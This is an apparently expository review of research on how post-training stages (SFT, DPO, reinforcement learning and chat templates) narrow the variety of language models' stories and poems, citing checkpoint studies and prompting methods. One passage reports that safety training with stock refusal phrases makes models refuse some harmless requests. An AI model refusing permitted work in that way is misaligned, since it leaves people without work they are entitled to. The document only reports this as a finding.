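A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the answers match. For the surveys, the researchers also measured how much probability would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the human one. The median fell from 32–76% to 6–11%, so the models had largely learned which answers people give and how often.

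These models had all been post-trained, which evidently didn't stop them from becoming varied again. But the human data supplied the new distribution, so the result is only weak evidence about what the models had retained. A model trained this way on fiction would acquire the range of the writers in its data, which might differ from the base model's. It could also need much more data, because story prompts, unlike survey questions, don't have a short, fixed list of possible answers.

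The study's theoretical guarantee is limited for long texts. The difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this bound is informative only when the divergence is below 1. The divergence adds up over every token, so it is unlikely to be that small for a story of several hundred tokens. Under preference optimization, more data would not necessarily close the gap, because even the ideal result of that training may not match the human distribution.

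### Speed as a test

A model that kept its creative range should need less training to show it again than a model that never had it. Recovery speed can therefore help distinguish relearning from new learning, but only with a control, because three thousand examples or a small number of updates might be enough to teach that range from scratch.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) made such a comparison with small models and artificial tasks. When further training seemed to have removed an ability, retraining restored it in far fewer steps than a baseline needed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the process for much longer and found that this advantage can disappear.

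Researchers trained small networks on an artificial language whose rules build sequences in four levels, from pairs of neighbouring tokens up to the whole sequence. They then continued training on text that used only half of the rules. The networks soon stopped using the other rules in their own output. But they still interpreted those rules correctly when they appeared in a prompt, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

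Of the two stages, the researchers attribute the loss of the rules from the output to training steadily pushing the weights in one direction, and the loss of understanding to accumulated random fluctuations. A steady push moves a weight by a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. Random fluctuations partly cancel out, so they move it by only about η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make the loss of the rules take ten times as many steps and the loss of understanding a hundred times as many. In runs at three learning rates, both losses followed the predicted scaling.

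Luo and colleagues retrained the networks on the full language and compared them with a network that started from random weights. When retraining began between the two stages, the networks relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them, especially at the highest level. After very long training on the restricted language, they relearned only the highest-level rules faster.

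However, the retrained networks always took longer to recover the lowest-level rules than the new network took to learn them, even while the retrained networks still understood those rules. A new network learns such simple rules almost at once, whereas a retrained one first has to undo its suppression of them. Slow recovery is therefore not good evidence that something was lost, although fast recovery relative to a control is good evidence that it survived.

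These relearning times come from a single run, but a small model trained on English and French showed a similar pattern. After further training on English alone, it stopped writing French long before the hundredth step. It recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data early enough, but its ability to relearn the language dropped sharply after longer training on English. None of these experiments used preference optimization, so it is unclear where a typical aligned model falls between these two stages.

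A comparable test for fiction would need a better control than random weights, because a new network would have to learn English before it could write any story. One option is to train two small base models on the same text, but with all stories set at sea removed from the second model's copy. Both would then go through the same post-training, after which either model should rarely write sea stories. If retraining on a few hundred sea stories restored the first model's original rate, while the second took several thousand to reach that rate, the first must have retained something useful.

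A stricter version would leave sea stories out of the retraining too. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar test for facts, which retrains models on paragraphs related to an erased concept but without the answers to the test questions, so any answers that return must have been suppressed. For fiction, the retraining set could contain many other kinds of unusual stories. If sea stories then reappeared in the first model and stayed rare in the second, the retraining data could not have supplied them.

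## Which training stage removes variety, and how much of it prompts bring back

Some developers of open models publish the weights after each stage of post-training. Researchers can sample stories from each checkpoint to see when variety falls. Several teams have done this, but they disagree about which stage causes the drop. One team also prompted each checkpoint for several answers, which gives some idea of which stages' losses a prompt can undo.

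### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

In the most detailed comparison, Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its Think models reason in writing before they answer, and its Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, while the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RLVR. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics and programming. They scored only the final answers, without the written reasoning.

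The table shows how much semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Models and tasks | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |
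| RL-Zero, stories | none | none | 0 | 100 |

For stories, SFT caused most of the loss of variety on both routes. The Vendi score of 16 stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.9 after Think's SFT and 3.2 after Instruct's, and both routes ended at 2.6. SFT also produced nearly all of the gain in judged quality. A language-model judge preferred the stories to the base model's 97% of the time after Think's SFT and 93% after Instruct's, and it preferred both final models' stories just over 97% of the time.

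Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. On average, this second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, and DPO then removed 23 points. DPO therefore caused the largest drop in the Instruct model's training after the first round of SFT. For stories, the second round restored only 12% of the diversity that the first had removed, compared with a median of 40% across tasks. The second round used about 2.2 million new examples, so even this modest recovery isn't evidence that the Think model had kept its range.

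Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early collapse to the data. Two related models generated all of Think's SFT examples, whereas Instruct's came from a wider set of sources. This explanation is plausible, since training a model to imitate output with little variety should reduce its own variety. But the two routes also differ in their starting weights and in whether the examples contain written reasoning, and no run varied only the number of sources.

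The RL-Zero results don't show that reinforcement learning preserves variety in fiction, because training may have barely changed the stories. The judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time. On a set of general instructions, the judge preferred the general-purpose RL-Zero model 77% of the time, and the model's diversity fell from 0.32 to 0.16. Evidently, reinforcement learning alone can halve a model's variety on tasks where it changes the answers.

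On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers also measured how much of the fall in diversity remained after they discarded wrong answers. The share was 83% for instructions with format requirements, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for one set of programming problems. Stories resemble the format tasks in that very different answers can all be acceptable, so much of their loss of diversity may be real narrowing.

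### Why other studies blame DPO

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, while checkpoints of the older OLMo 2 wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT. Size may matter, but a comparison of two models can't separate its effect from other differences in their training.

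In a second open pipeline, SFT again removed more variety than preference optimization did. The branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with SFT, then to 2.17 with either DPO or the usual RLHF algorithm. Iterative DPO, which collects new judgments on the model's current answers instead of using a fixed set, avoided part of that last drop, so DPO's effect depends on the variant used.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) also studied narratives in *Mind the Gap* and, according to Karouzos and colleagues, found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO. *Mind the Gap* also tests a decoding method meant to reverse the narrowing by pulling the aligned model's token choices toward the base model's. Diversity rose modestly for most models, with Llama 3.1 8B an exception. The aligned model still determined which tokens were eligible, so a token it had made very improbable couldn't return. Any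 variety that returned may have come from the base model.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*. They cut each story off at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and sampled five continuations from each. They then used an embedding model that responds to style rather than content to measure how much the writing varied. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

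| Checkpoint | Spread of style across stories (human = 1) | Spread among continuations of one opening (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1 |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DPO and RLVR | 0.49–0.52 | 0.37–0.43 |

Which stage removed more variety depends on how variety is measured, even for the same checkpoints. SFT caused nearly all of the loss in spread across stories. In the spread among continuations of one opening, a measure closer to what mode collapse means, DPO caused more than twice as much loss as SFT.

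The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors'. SFT brought it to slightly below the human level, and DPO then cut it to about half. SFT therefore removed most of the base model's variety, but DPO caused most of the shortfall relative to human fiction. The base model also expressed conflict more often, in about 47% of its sentences, compared with 20% of the human authors' sentences and 7.5% of the fully trained model's.

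These results are compatible with those from Olmo 3, where the models wrote from short prompts and the measure compared meanings. A continuation that starts at least 40% of the way through a story takes its characters and much of its plot from the earlier text. If SFT mainly reduces the number of different plots a model produces, a test of style in continuations would largely miss that reduction.

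The same set of answers can point to different training stages depending on how variety is measured. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions from checkpoints of Zephyr, an open chat model, and grouped similar answers together. All ten answers fell into one group on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO, which Liu takes as evidence that DPO is the cause. But the average number of groups fell by almost the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01. Counting only the questions with a single group gives more weight to whichever stage comes last, because a model that already gives less varied answers needs a smaller further loss of variety to reach one group.

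The order of the stages can also make SFT look worse. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had much less variety left by then. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are nearly alike, the preferred and rejected ones are too, so DPO has little to change. A stage's measured effect therefore depends on what came before it, and no ranking of SFT and DPO is likely to hold for every training recipe.

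The content of the training data may matter more than the method. According to Li and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced recurring names, settings and professions in model-written stories to preference data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that the same work traced one such pattern, a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. If these accounts are right, a few thousand stories can have a lasting effect on a model's fiction.

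### Safety training

The survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that researchers also widely attribute homogenization to safety-driven post-training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. One work it cites for this is the controlled comparison by Kirk and colleagues, which used summaries of Reddit posts. That experiment is better evidence that preference optimization can narrow a model's outputs without any training in refusals.

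*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) examines safety data in which the example refusals reuse stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". Models trained on these examples also refuse some harmless requests. Such refusals might block a few dark stories, but they are not evidence that the same training makes the remaining stories more alike.

None of the checkpoint studies isolates the effect of safety training, because each compares whole training stages, which can mix safety examples with others. An experiment could isolate it by training two copies of a model on the same data, with the safety examples removed for one copy, and comparing the stories they write.

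### Poems from the Tulu checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether prompts can undo the loss of variety from each training stage. They had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu checkpoints, all built on the same Llama base model, continue poems. At every stage they compared a direct request with verbalized sampling, which asks for five poems and a probability for each.

The base model's semantic diversity was 45.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. With direct requests, the score fell 24.6 points to 20.8 after SFT, then another 10 points to 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30 at every stage, about two thirds of the base level.

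| Step | Direct request | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|
| From base to SFT | 24.6 | about 15 |
| From SFT to DPO | 10.0 | about 0 |

On the simplest reading, DPO only suppressed poems the model could still write, since its whole effect disappears when the request changes. SFT's effect was more lasting, as the prompt recovered over a third of the lost diversity but left 15 points missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that diversity still drops after SFT, and add that models need SFT to follow instructions.

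This reading fits the theory of the two methods. In the ideal case, preference optimization reweights the answers a model already gives without removing any, and a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Plain SFT has no such penalty.

The evidence for it is much weaker than it looks, though. One problem is that the score could have stayed at 30 even if DPO narrowed the range of poems the model draws on. As with lists of jokes, a model that went from writing new poems in every list to returning the same five each time could lose as little as a sixth of its score, falling from 30 to 25. DPO may also have made the model better at producing varied lists, which could offset that loss.

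The comparison with the base model is also uneven, because it sets poems from verbalized sampling lists against a base-model score obtained without lists. If the base model wrote lists too, its score might rise, widening the gap beyond 15 points. If many of its poems were broken, less of the gap would reflect useful variety. The base model may not follow a verbalized sampling request reliably, so showing it a few example lists on other topics would give a fairer comparison.

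The test also covers only one model family and one task, and another study of the same family suggests that the task matters. SFT removed over half of the variety in these poems. In the stories that Shypula and colleagues collected from the 70-billion-parameter models, SFT removed only a twentieth of the variety, and DPO caused most of the loss. If prompts can undo DPO's effect, they might recover most of the variety in Tulu's stories, but nobody has tried verbalized sampling in that experiment.

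On the same poem scores, SFT removed 54% of the initial diversity, and DPO removed 48% of what was left. Proportionally, the two stages were almost equally severe, and SFT removed more points mostly because it came first, when there was more diversity to remove.

### The chat template

SFT usually changes a model's prompt format as well as its weights. A base model receives plain text, while a chat model receives each request inside a chat template, a fixed set of special markers and role labels that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. Some of the apparent loss of variety during SFT may therefore come from the template.

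Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five chat models the same requests with and without their chat templates. All five wrote more varied stories without the templates. On one collection of story prompts, semantic diversity rose from 0.33 to 0.42 for an aligned Llama 3 model and from 0.52 to 0.62 for the SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model. Removing the template changed no weights and added no content to the request, so any good stories that appeared only without it had been suppressed rather than lost.

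Models produced less variety with even a light chat template than with none, whether the researchers replaced the special markers with meaningless ones or kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". With the full template, the models' next-token probabilities were already more concentrated at the start of an answer, where a story's premise usually takes shape.

Asking for creativity inside the template did little to make stories more diverse. In a small Llama model, it raised diversity on the same prompts from 0.329 to 0.343, about a tenth of the gain from removing the template, which raised diversity to 0.477. This doesn't rule out better prompts, since verbalized sampling also works inside a chat window.

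Some of the variety gained without a template may come from models not following the request. A 3-billion-parameter model that Yun and colleagues trained scored 0.31 on an instruction-following test with its template and 0.16 without it. On general requests, a reward model also gave higher scores to the answers written with the template. The study didn't rate the stories' quality, so it doesn't show how many of the new ones were good.

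The same small model, trained on the same instructions without a template, scored 0.53 for diversity on one set of story prompts, compared with 0.42 for the version trained and used with a template. It also gave better answers to general requests. On two other story tests, it was more diverse by only 0.01 to 0.03. So the format used in training can affect variety even when the examples are identical, though the effect isn't consistent.

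These results weaken the evidence from some of the checkpoint studies that SFT reduces variety. Yang and colleagues applied chat templates only to the aligned models, and Li and colleagues gave the base model bare story openings but gave the later checkpoints a chat instruction. Comparing the base and SFT models therefore changes both the weights and the prompt format. The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem, because both checkpoints use the same format. Also running the SFT checkpoint without its template would give a fairer estimate of the effect of SFT's weight changes.

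### Whether changes at the time of use can be enough

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot fix the collapse on their own. They base this on one such change, switching off the Think models' written reasoning, which they report did not restore variety.

Their detailed results are a little less uniform. Story diversity in the final Think model rose from 0.199 to 0.245, closing about 13% of the gap with the base model, and the judge preferred its stories to the base model's 93% of the time, down from 97%. Diversity in summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the judge then preferred the summaries to the reference versions only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so much of that variety probably came from bad summaries.

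A prompt that asks for something different can do much more than this. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' work on character names, turning reasoning on or off did not change how often names repeated, but asking the models to propose several sets of names removed most of the repetition.

The conclusion holds up if it means that no known change at the time of use fully restores diversity. Even with verbalized sampling, the Tulu models stayed a third below their base model's score. But the same prompt nearly tripled the diversity of the poems after DPO, so the conclusion is wrong if it means that such changes achieve little.

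The Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, so researchers could run verbalized sampling on them too. The most informative comparison would be between the Think and Instruct models just after SFT. Direct requests gave them similar story diversity, 0.24 and 0.28, but Instruct had since trained on examples from many more sources. If a prompt brought out far more good stories from Instruct than from Think, that would show that the models differed in what they could still write, despite their similar scores.
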